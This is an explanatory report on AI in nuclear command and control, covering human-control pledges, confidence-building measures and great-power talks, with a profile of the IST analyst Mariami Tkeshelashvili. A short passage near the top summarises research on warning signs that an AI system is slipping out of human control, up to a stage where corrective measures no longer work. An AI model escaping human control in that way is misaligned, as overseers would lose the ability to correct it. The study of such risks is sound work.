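# Mariami Tkeshelashvili's policy recommendations on AI in nuclear command and control

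## Who Mariami Tkeshelashvili is and what the recommendations say

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors and networks that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. Nuclear-armed states have automated parts of this system since the Cold War. Newer forms of AI could automate more of it, and governments, researchers and think tanks are debating which limits on that automation a state should set on its own and which it could agree on with its rivals.

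Mariami Tkeshelashvili is Director for Artificial Intelligence Security Policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. According to IST's profile, *Mariami Tkeshelashvili*, the role includes leading the AI Risk Reduction Initiative, which works with people across the AI field to identify risks from the most advanced models and develop technical and policy responses. An earlier fellowship at the Johns Hopkins University Emerging Technologies Initiative covered the national security implications of AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Tkeshelashvili's IST publications are mostly about how AI fails inside organisations and how to detect problems in time. IST's *Navigating AI Compliance* introduces a study by Tkeshelashvili and Tiffany Saade that examined 11 compliance failures for lessons that AI builders and users could apply. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part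 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) covers strategies for preventing such failures. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes warning signs that an AI system is slipping out of human control. In its summary of that work, IST sets out a scale whose fifth level is a state in which corrective measures no longer work, and expects loss of control to emerge gradually.

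Tkeshelashvili is also credited with co-authoring a set of recommendations to nuclear-armed states on AI in NC3. A search did not find the text, so its title, date, co-authors and wording are unconfirmed, and nothing below should be taken as Tkeshelashvili's own position on nuclear weapons. The recommendations reportedly cover human control of nuclear decisions, declarations by individual states, confidence-building measures, norms for testing, and unofficial dialogue. Other people have published versions of all these measures.

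The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a separate project on the subject. Its *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* lists five experts for the project, including IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and its director of nuclear policy, Sylvia Mishra, but not Tkeshelashvili. The project now has four working groups, on competition in AI, global perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. In IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), the organisers warn that some nuclear-armed states may adopt AI faster than others, which could upset strategic stability. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in a rapid build-up. It depends largely on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after an attack. IST planned to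 deliver the project's final recommendations to senior decision-makers by late 2026.

### From a sensor to an order

The US system is the best documented. Suppose a missile leaves a silo on another continent. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust, usually within about a minute. Computers on the ground turn the raw signal into a track with a launch point and a rough heading, and operators check whether the track makes sense. The report goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, whose officers must say how confident they are that North America is under attack.

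Some minutes later, the missile rises into view of ground-based radars. The United States looks for agreement between two physically different kinds of sensor, here infrared and radar, before it treats a warning as solid. If the warning holds up, the military command centres and the president join a conference call. Officers describe the attack and the options that planners prepared long before. Only the president has the authority to order a nuclear strike. After the president confirms their identity with a code, the Pentagon's command centre turns the president's choice into a short coded message and sends it to the crews of silos, submarines and bombers. The crews check the message against codes they already hold, then carry out the order.

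All this has to happen before the missile lands. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast takes perhaps half that. Detection, assessment and transmission use up much of the time, which can leave a president ten minutes or less to decide.

The second sensor matters because an alarm from both sensors is much more likely to be real than an alarm from one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that the satellites would certainly detect it but also raise a false alarm one day in a thousand. Over a million days, they would produce about a thousand false alarms and one true one, so any single alarm would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. If radars had the same false alarm rate but their errors were independent of the satellites', both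 would be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, and an alarm from both would have about an even chance of being real. This improvement depends entirely on the errors being independent. If the same software handles both feeds, and a fault in it can put a false attack into each, agreement between them adds very little.

Something similar happened on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario entered the live warning computers and screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches.

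Specialists call the last step in the chain, the president's choice to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them, a nuclear employment decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) notes that in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical both to starting nuclear use and to ending it.

### Where AI could enter

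The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) closely examines three parts of NC3, which are a useful guide to where AI could do the most good or harm.

Strategic warning means establishing that an attack is under way or being prepared. An AI tool might distinguish missile launches from other sources of heat, or search satellite images and intercepted signals for signs that another state is readying its forces. Decision support comes next. A tool might condense hundreds of reports into a briefing for a commander, or estimate how an adversary would respond to each option. Adaptive targeting means revising strike plans as circumstances change, for instance when a mobile launcher moves or an earlier strike has destroyed a target. Software could reassign weapons to targets in minutes, much faster than human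 planners could.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects AI to play a larger role first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools as the United States overhauls its nuclear forces. Both supply information that reaches the president, so they can affect a launch decision without having any authority to launch a weapon. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and a member of IST's executive committee on AI and NC3, makes the same point in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* and worries that AI spread through the wider system could give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make decisions.

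Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, counts predictive maintenance and operational planning among the areas where AI could make the nuclear enterprise more efficient. Predictive maintenance means estimating from sensor readings and repair records when a part will fail. A wrong estimate may lead to an unnecessary inspection or leave a radar out of service. Such errors can be serious, but they do not produce a false warning of attack.

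How worrying any of these uses is depends a good deal on the kind of AI involved. Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote a technical primer on this question, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, to prepare for a workshop that IST held in April 2025. They point out that automation and AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, so they had to establish what counts as "novel" AI before anyone could discuss its risks. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, also reports that NC3 already uses older AI techniques.

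Those older tools are mostly narrow and rule-based, a category that Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also separates from other AI models. In a rule-based system, engineers write the conditions themselves. A launch detector might raise an alarm if a heat source is brighter than a set threshold, stays visible over several scans and moves along a path that a missile could follow. When such a system goes wrong, an engineer can usually trace the fault to a particular condition and rewrite it. But the system can fail in situations the engineers did not foresee. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for American missile launches, and the system reported an attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

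Machine learning replaces the written conditions with a statistical model. Developers give the model many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Such a detector can pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to write down. But it has no list of conditions that people can read, and a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence that it will handle unfamiliar ones. This is a problem in nuclear warning because nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers must rely on test launches, exercises and simulations.

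The newest general models, including the large language models behind chatbots, are made by the same process on a far larger scale, and one model can do many tasks. A launch detector gives its operator a flag and perhaps a confidence score. A general model could give a commander three paragraphs on what the launch probably means and suggest a response. Those paragraphs would read just as smoothly if they contained an invented fact, an error that engineers call a hallucination. The officer would then have a few minutes to check a whole argument instead of only a reading, as earlier officers did.

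### What the proposed measures mean

Human control is the principle that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is one of Lin's five principles for AI in a nuclear context. The principle is widely shared, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity on where individual states stand or what the central terms mean. A human is usually said to be "in the loop" when a system cannot complete a given action without a person's approval. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that can act without approval, and may step in to stop it. Because both phrases refer to a particular action, a state could keep a person in the loop for launch orders and still let software filter every report that person sees.

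Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It tends to be stronger when the machine has usually been right and time is short. A formal requirement for human approval does not prevent it by itself, because the person may approve whatever appears on the screen. Petrov's case is famous partly because he doubted the computer's warning.

One recommendation is for each nuclear-armed state to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, and perhaps to say which other steps need a person's approval. The reason is that a machine's error in making that decision could start or prolong a nuclear war.

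A state can make such a commitment in a unilateral declaration, which it issues publicly without waiting for others to match it. Its advantage is speed, since no one has to negotiate. In a joint statement, two or more governments agree on the same wording, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did on human control in November 2024.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes states less likely to misread each other but does not limit their weapons. If one state's warning system produced a strange reading during a crisis, its leaders could use a hotline to ask the other side about it. Two states or a larger group can adopt such measures. The group mentioned most often is the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Pakistan, North Korea and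 Israel also have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal, and none of the four is included in P5 talks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published its own list of CBMs for AI in NC3 in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a paper by other authors.

Testing and evaluation uses trials and analysis, before and during a system's use, to establish whether it works as required and how it fails. The aim is to find failures in a laboratory or an exercise rather than in a crisis. Testers could feed a warning tool corrupted sensor data, or measure how often officers catch its mistakes in an exercise. A norm in this area would be a shared expectation about what a state tests before it puts AI into NC3. Each state would still run its own trials, very likely in secret, and a recommendation would be aimed at the military commands and developers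 who do the work as well as at political leaders.

Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks that mix officials with private experts Track 1.5, and talks between private experts only Track 2. Retired officers and scientists in a Track 2 meeting cannot commit their governments, which leaves them freer to work through a hypothetical failure or try out a definition that their governments are not ready to adopt. If an idea seems workable, the participants can take it home to officials, who may then raise it in Track 1. A recommendation for Track 2 dialogue therefore needs to reach both the experts and institutions that would hold the meetings and the governments that would have to let their citizens attend and then listen to what they report.

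## National declarations and the Biden–Xi statement on human control

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the United States and China took their first common position on who should decide to use nuclear weapons. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing AI for military use. An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024).

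The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI risks, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it concerned the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine. The word "maintain" implies that people already have control, so neither government had to change anything to comply. The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could detect an attack, interpret intelligence, draft the strike options and transmit the order without breaching it. The statement does not address ending a nuclear exchange or give either side a way to verify the other's compliance.

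The statement is also not legally binding. It appears in a readout, which is a government's own account of a meeting, with no signatures and no procedure for settling disputes. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan called the statement a basic principle to build on and said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a longer-term risk that two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI might agree on almost nothing in either field.

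A reporter asked what had changed since China recently declined to endorse a text from an international summit in Seoul that also called for human control of nuclear use. Sullivan would not explain China's reasons, but said that there had been no such agreement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in 2023, and now there was one. Official talks on AI were held in Geneva in May 2024, but Dawn reported that they were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, and talks on nuclear arms had stalled. There therefore seems to have been no expert process that could turn the Lima sentence into rules.

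### What Trump and Xi have done since

Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would maintain the Lima statement. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. No public account of those meetings appears to repeat the statement, and neither leader appears to have renounced it.

After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump claimed a good understanding with Xi on "the concept of denuclearization". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in a statement on the visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Both governments adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but China uses it as much for politics and economics as for the military balance. On AI, the leaders agreed only that their governments should talk, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental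 dialogue on AI* (2026).

At the Washington summit in September, the United States and China named those talks and added a channel for emergencies. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the channel would handle AI incidents, but that it was unclear which incidents would count. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi said that AI development should always be "under human control", while Trump wrote on social media of keeping AI "exactly where it is".

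The leaders came closest to the Lima statement in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's report of the remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure AI always remains under human control, but does not refer to military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

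On Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it covers major military operations, which include nuclear strikes and many conventional ones. But it is also weaker, because an officer who starts a program that then selects the targets and the moment of attack is "involved" in the operation without controlling it. The evidence for it is also thinner, since it rests on a television interview with one side's treasury secretary, whereas both governments included the Lima principle in their official summaries. Trump and Xi have kept the general idea but have not formally reaffirmed the nuclear commitment or made it more precise.

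### What each nuclear-armed state has promised

Two years before the Lima statement, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had gone further. In a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise beyond the president's or prime minister's choice to the warnings and assessments behind it. The three governments did not say which actions are critical, so each can decide for itself whether using a tool to sort satellite images is one of them. Britain also promised in its 2022 defence AI policy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems.

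The US commitment has so far outlasted the Biden administration, at least within the military. In a 2025 posture statement to Congress, after Trump had returned to office, US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear operations, described AI as a way to help people decide faster while authority remains with humans. Congress had already included a version of the principle in the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. The act states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but this statement sets no penalty and cuts off no funding. A stricter 2023 bill would have barred federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

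| Commitment | States | What people must control or take part in | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Joint political pledge |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to starting and ending nuclear use | National policy |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A point in official summaries |
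| Defence act, December 2024 | United States | Execution of the president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | The launch of major military operations | Remarks by the US treasury secretary |

China's clearest commitment is still the one it made in Lima. Its long-standing no-first-use policy limits when it would use nuclear weapons, but not how much AI could influence that decision.

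Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made a comparable national pledge about AI. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, India's allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise retaliation, and Pakistan assigns such decisions to a National Command Authority. All these rules assume a human decision-maker, but they specify which people hold authority and were not meant to limit software. A pledge would be difficult for Israel because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

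Russia might have moved slightly toward a commitment on human control. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in China in November 2026, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). An agreement on nuclear risks could concern anything from missile tests to hotlines, so it should count as a Russian pledge on human control only if its text contains one.

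North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. A computer would not necessarily launch the weapons, since officers could carry out orders that Kim Jong Un gave in advance. But the law serves as a public warning that North Korea would respond without waiting for a new decision from Kim, and a pledge of human control would weaken that warning.

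### How a pledge is supposed to work

If Chinese planners believed a US computer could order a launch by itself, they would worry that a fault or a misread exercise might start a war that no American had chosen. They might then keep more of their own missiles ready to fire at short notice, which would worry planners in Washington. A credible unilateral US declaration that people will stay in charge of launches would remove one reason for China to do this.

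Credibility is the weak point of these declarations, because a rival cannot inspect the software in another state's command centres, and a government that had automated its launch decisions could make the same promise just as easily. A declaration is most credible when the state gives something up by making it, such as a system that its armed forces wanted. If Sullivan was right that nobody was about to automate the decision, the United States and China gave up almost nothing by making the Lima statement.

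A declaration can have more effect at home, where it doesn't depend on a rival believing it. Once human control is official policy, it can become a requirement for contractors, and officers can cite it when they object to a design. Legislators can ask a commander in a public hearing whether a new system complies. Although the US defence act has no penalties, it makes the policy harder to reverse, because a later president can rewrite a posture review alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

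Supporters also hope that other states will follow. China's agreement in Lima came two years after the three Western powers made their commitment and uses similar wording, but Sullivan refused to discuss China's motives, so it is unclear whether the earlier pledge influenced the agreement. If it did, China adopted only the narrowest part of the pledge, accepting human control of the decision and leaving out the actions that inform it.

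### When a person decides but a machine shapes the choice

That omission is central to the dispute over what human control means, because a person may approve a launch based on reports that software has already filtered.

In a hypothetical scenario, a submarine close to the US coast appears to have fired four missiles, which would land in about fifteen minutes. An AI tool combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. Three minutes in, it reports a probable attack with 95% confidence. The report is wrong because a recent software update has made the tool misread the satellite data. No radar has detected a missile, but the tool classifies the missing radar track as a gap in coverage and lists it near the bottom of the summary.

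The duty officer, who has watched the tool give the right answer in hundreds of exercises, has about a minute to respond and confirms the warning. On the conference call, senior commanders read the same summary. The president hears "95%" and three options ranked by another program, and has perhaps six minutes to choose. If the president orders a strike, a human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, and people have approved every step before it.

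Putting more people in the chain may not help much. Three officers who each catch nine in ten false alarms would together miss only one in a thousand, provided they judge independently. If all three defer to the same display, they will tend to miss the same alarms, and the figure could be closer to one in ten. (The numbers are invented, but the effect of shared reliance is real.)

Automation bias of this kind has contributed to deaths in conventional war. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet, returning from a mission over Iraq, as an incoming anti-radar missile. The Patriot's crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Having a human in the loop did not prevent the shootdown. Other faults contributed, including a probable failure of the jet's identification signal, so the accident is limited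 evidence of how people treat a machine's advice.

Stanislav Petrov did better in 1983 with less capable equipment. The Soviet warning system reported only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more, so he could weigh the computer's report against a belief that did not come from it. An officer has much less to weigh a report against when the same tool supplies the data, the interpretation and the reasons for believing that interpretation.

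This objection is a good reason to distrust a bare promise of human control, but it does not make the idea meaningless. No president has ever examined raw infrared data, and officers summarised and omitted information long before AI. Human control depends on whether the people in the chain can still find an error in the time they have. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards, and one way is to specify human control separately for each function.

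For warning, a state could require that at least one sensor's data reach officers without passing through the AI tool, and that an officer record a judgement before seeing the tool's. In the example above, someone would then have seen the blank radar screen from the start. For decision support, the state could require the briefing to show which statements came from software and where the sources disagree. It could also require a planner to approve any change of target before it became one of the president's options. For transmission, it could let software carry and check orders, including orders to stop, but never create them.

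Rules this specific have drawbacks. An extra check takes time, and in the submarine case a minute is a large part of the time the president has. Governments would also be reluctant to publish details that might help an enemy deceive their warning systems. A state could avoid this by publishing the general rule for each function and keeping the technical standard secret, though rivals would then have to take more on trust. The 2022 working paper is the best starting point among existing texts, because the promise in it already covers the actions that inform a decision.

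### Why a state might prefer not to promise

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that a government might make its threats more effective by giving up control of its nuclear weapons. This is a reason to doubt the argument's assumption so far that states want to keep people in control and need only work out how.

Nuclear threats are often hard to believe. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that comes to Estonia's aid. If NATO could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, carrying out the threat would be disastrous for Russia too, so NATO leaders may well conclude that a Russian president would back down. The threat would be easier to believe if a machine were set to launch when NATO intervened, because the launch would not depend on the president's decision at the last moment.

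The threat can work without being certain. Suppose a NATO government would accept up to a one in a hundred chance of a nuclear attack to defend Estonia. It would intervene if it put the chance that a Russian president would attack at one in a thousand, but it would stay out if automation raised that estimate to one in twenty, even though it would still think an attack unlikely.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public, using the Estonia scenario. Respondents found Russia's threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. The evidence is useful because some respondents might have a say in such a crisis. But the crisis was hypothetical, and the answers show how a target might react, not whether a leader would build the system. A leader would have to accept that a false alarm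 could start a nuclear war without any further decision, and many rulers, especially autocrats, would dislike handing that power to anything else. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous.

States may also automate for defensive reasons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level official. They also note that the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. The current pledges leave a gap for such systems. Because an official would still have made the final choice under Perimeter, a state could operate something similar and claim to have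 kept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A state that sees value in automated threats, or fears losing its leaders in a first strike, therefore has reason to avoid a pledge or word it loosely. Pledges from such states would also reassure their rivals most. The United States gives up less by committing, because its submarines at sea could retaliate even after a surprise attack and its policy already reserves the launch decision for the president.

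A pledge could still make an automated threat harder to use. The threat works only if the target knows about the machine and believes that nobody will switch it off. A government that had publicly promised human control would have to disown that promise before anyone took the threat seriously. Doing so would give its rivals some warning and its own officials a chance to object.

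## Confidence-building measures and talks between nuclear-armed states

A government can use information even from a rival it distrusts if it can check that information against its own observations. Missile-launch notices are a confidence-building measure (CBM) that works this way. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other at least 24 hours before any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area.

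Suppose Russia plans to test a missile from Plesetsk, in its north-west, towards a range on the Kamchatka peninsula. The day before, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre in Moscow sends a message in a fixed format to its counterpart at the State Department in Washington. Staff there pass it to the crews who watch the warning satellites. When the satellites detect the missile's exhaust, the crews compare the launch site and date with the notice. After tracking the missile for a few minutes, they see it heading east across Siberia, not north over the Arctic, and do not escalate the alarm. The notice does not have to explain the missile's design or the purpose of the test.

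Russia would gain very little by lying in such a notice, because American sensors would expose the lie within minutes. But the notice must reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. Aides brought Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase before trackers established that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

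Sahil Shah, writing on Britain in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), calls the American and Russian centres the gold standard for crisis communication. Both centres operate around the clock and have never lost contact with each other. Most other pairs of P5 states have nothing comparable, and no channel links all five.

### What a notice about AI would contain

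No nuclear-armed states appear to have agreed on a similar notice for AI in NC3. As a rough sketch, such a notice would probably need two kinds of message.

One confidence-building measure would be a standing notice in which each government tells the others, once a year and before any major change, which NC3 functions use AI, which never will, and which steps need a person's approval. Each government would withhold the model, training data, alarm thresholds and error rates, since an enemy could use them to work out how to fool the system.

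The other message would be an incident notice. Suppose an American AI tool misreads satellite data at 02:00 and reports that Russia is preparing to attack. A commander sends bombers to other airfields to protect them. Analysts find the mistake twenty minutes later, but by then Russia has seen the bombers move and has no explanation. At 02:25 the American centre sends a message saying that the bombers moved because of a false report, that nobody has ordered an attack, and that the aircraft will return by 04:00. The message does not identify the software or the fault. Russia can then check whether the bombers return.

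An expert roundtable in Geneva in December 2024 recommended such a channel for any doubts about an AI system or malfunctions in one. The emergency channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve this purpose if the two governments decide that a fault in a nuclear warning system counts as an AI incident.

An incident notice is harder to make work than a launch notice because a state can announce a missile test in advance but can report a malfunction only after it has started. The state must also discover its own error, which may take a while if the faulty output looks normal, and then admit a weakness to a rival, which governments hesitate to do. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it, and India publicly acknowledged the accident only two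 days later. An AI agreement would therefore work better if it set a deadline in minutes and let the duty officer send the first message without political clearance.

An attacker could also report a "malfunction" to cover real preparations. The receiving side should treat such a message as a reason to reassess the threat, and lower its guard only if the bombers do turn back. Shah adds that AI is making people less sure that information and the channels carrying it are authentic. The Moscow–Washington hotline has carried written messages since 1963, which makes a faked voice less of a problem, but any new channel would need strong authentication from the start.

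### The measures in the 2023 study

A 2023 Institute for Security and Technology study by Alexa Wehsener, Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Philip Reiner collected a much wider set of measures. The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the work, which included interviews and panels with scientists, engineers, policymakers and academics in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, and a table-top exercise in which players made decisions in a fictional crisis.

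The players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. This preference can coexist with automation bias. A leader who uses an AI tool for the first time may dismiss it, while an operator who has seen it be right hundreds of times may stop checking it. The study left open whether more familiarity would close the gap. Training for leaders has to address both too much trust and too little, because a leader who ignores a machine's correct "no attack" assessment is also dangerous.

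Wehsener and colleagues thought a full arms control agreement on AI was unlikely, partly because states do not yet know what they would gain or lose from one. They proposed four groups of confidence-building measures instead. An appendix arranges the measures on twelve scales, each running from steps that take little effort and international collaboration to steps that take a lot of both.

| Group of measures | Example from the easy end | Example from the demanding end |
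|---|---|---|
| Limits on military use of AI | An official rules out an AI-run "dead hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign a multilateral agreement |
| Safety and responsible use | An official promises a human in the loop for launch-related AI | A multilateral agreement requires one for certain NC3 systems |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident | The US president calls Russian and Chinese counterparts on a shared hotline |
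| Education and collaboration | A department arranges briefings by AI experts | Officials and researchers from several states meet regularly |

The scales rate the difficulty of each measure but not its value, so a minister cannot use them to judge whether a year of briefings is worth as much as one hotline. One test, drawn from launch notices, is whether the receiver can check the message and whether it will reach the right people in time. Crisis communication does best on this test, and a public statement about limits does worst because the rival has nothing to check it against.

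### Checking a claim about software

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists the difficulty of verification as one of its five principles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, could count the warheads on a missile. Software has nothing comparable to count, and a state could show inspectors a program that requires human approval, then install a different one after they leave. A thorough inspection would also show the inspectors how to attack the system, so no state is likely to allow one.

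Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology study suggested a "zero-knowledge" software review, a cryptographic technique that lets a program's owner prove that the program has some property without revealing the program itself. In principle, a state could prove that its software never releases a launch message without codes from two officers. This is plausible for a small program with fixed rules but much harder for a large model that learned its behaviour from data. The proof would also apply only to the program the state submitted, so someone would still have to inspect the command bunker to confirm that the same program runs there.

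The more practical reply is to choose measures that need no inspection. Russia can check a message about bombers by watching the bombers, but it can check a standing notice only indirectly, by comparing it with American budgets, contracts and exercises. This comparison would catch a careless lie but probably miss a careful one, which is a reason not to rely heavily on standing notices.

Transparency also carries risks. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), private experts from the five states warned that a country would lose faith in its deterrent if it believed AI had let an adversary find all its nuclear weapons. It might then use them earlier in a crisis. A state with a small arsenal depends heavily on concealment, so its officials could reasonably suspect that questions about AI are intelligence gathering. Asking only about rules and procedures, not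 sensors or locations, reduces this problem. The experts still thought governments had little incentive to publish anything while tensions were high.

### What the P5 have discussed officially

The P5 process, which began with a conference in London in September 2009, would be the obvious place to negotiate a notice for all five states. Its members take turns as chair, act by consensus and do not negotiate treaties there. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026), they issued regular joint positions until 2016 but have been unable to do so more recently. The main exception was the leaders' statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

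Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In *The Potential of the P5 Process*, Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state, reports that the five states have since met less often and at a level two ranks lower. He says these meetings cover nuclear posture and risk reduction, and that some participants find them more substantive than the senior talks.

Official accounts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* record P5 meetings in Riyadh and Geneva in 2024 under Russia's chairmanship, and one in Dubai that December under China's, where experts discussed nuclear doctrines. Britain took the chair in September 2025. By the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it had reported two meetings on doctrines, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce risk, the later one in December 2025. There appears to be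 no public account of a later meeting, and none of the accounts cited here mentions AI. In April 2026, Shah also found no structured P5 discussion of AI, and proposed a working group with technologists in each delegation.

Russia and, to a lesser extent, China have resisted agreeing to new risk-reduction measures, although Shah reports that both have recently been willing to discuss particular tools. Tianjiao Jiang, writing on China for the same European Leadership Network series, attributes Beijing's reluctance to its view that the root of the danger is other states' readiness to contemplate nuclear war, and that hotlines and notices cannot make up for this. China would prefer a treaty in which all five promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

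Jiang thinks political statements of restraint are the most urgent step in current circumstances, but Shah does not consider statements alone a credible contribution. Shah is right that a statement does not help an officer who sees a strange reading on the screen. But a statement may be what China will accept first, and Jiang reports that China supports international rules for military AI. A P5 agenda that paired AI incident notices with a serious discussion of no first use would at least test whether China objects to the notices themselves or to discussing them separately from no first use.

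The United States has its own proposal for five-way talks on strategic stability. In May 2026, China objected to treaty-review language that reflected this proposal. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes it as unclear how the proposal differed from the existing P5 process.

### How the five responded in Seoul and at the UN

States have discussed AI in NC3 more openly in larger forums, where the nuclear-armed states' positions are less consistent than their pledges suggest. The September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action. It covers human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, in almost the same words as the 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those three states endorsed the Blueprint, but China and Russia did not.

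On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that AI will not start a nuclear decision on its own, and called for confidence-building measures to support this. It also cited, with apparent approval, the Lima statement by the United States and China and the pledge by France and Britain.

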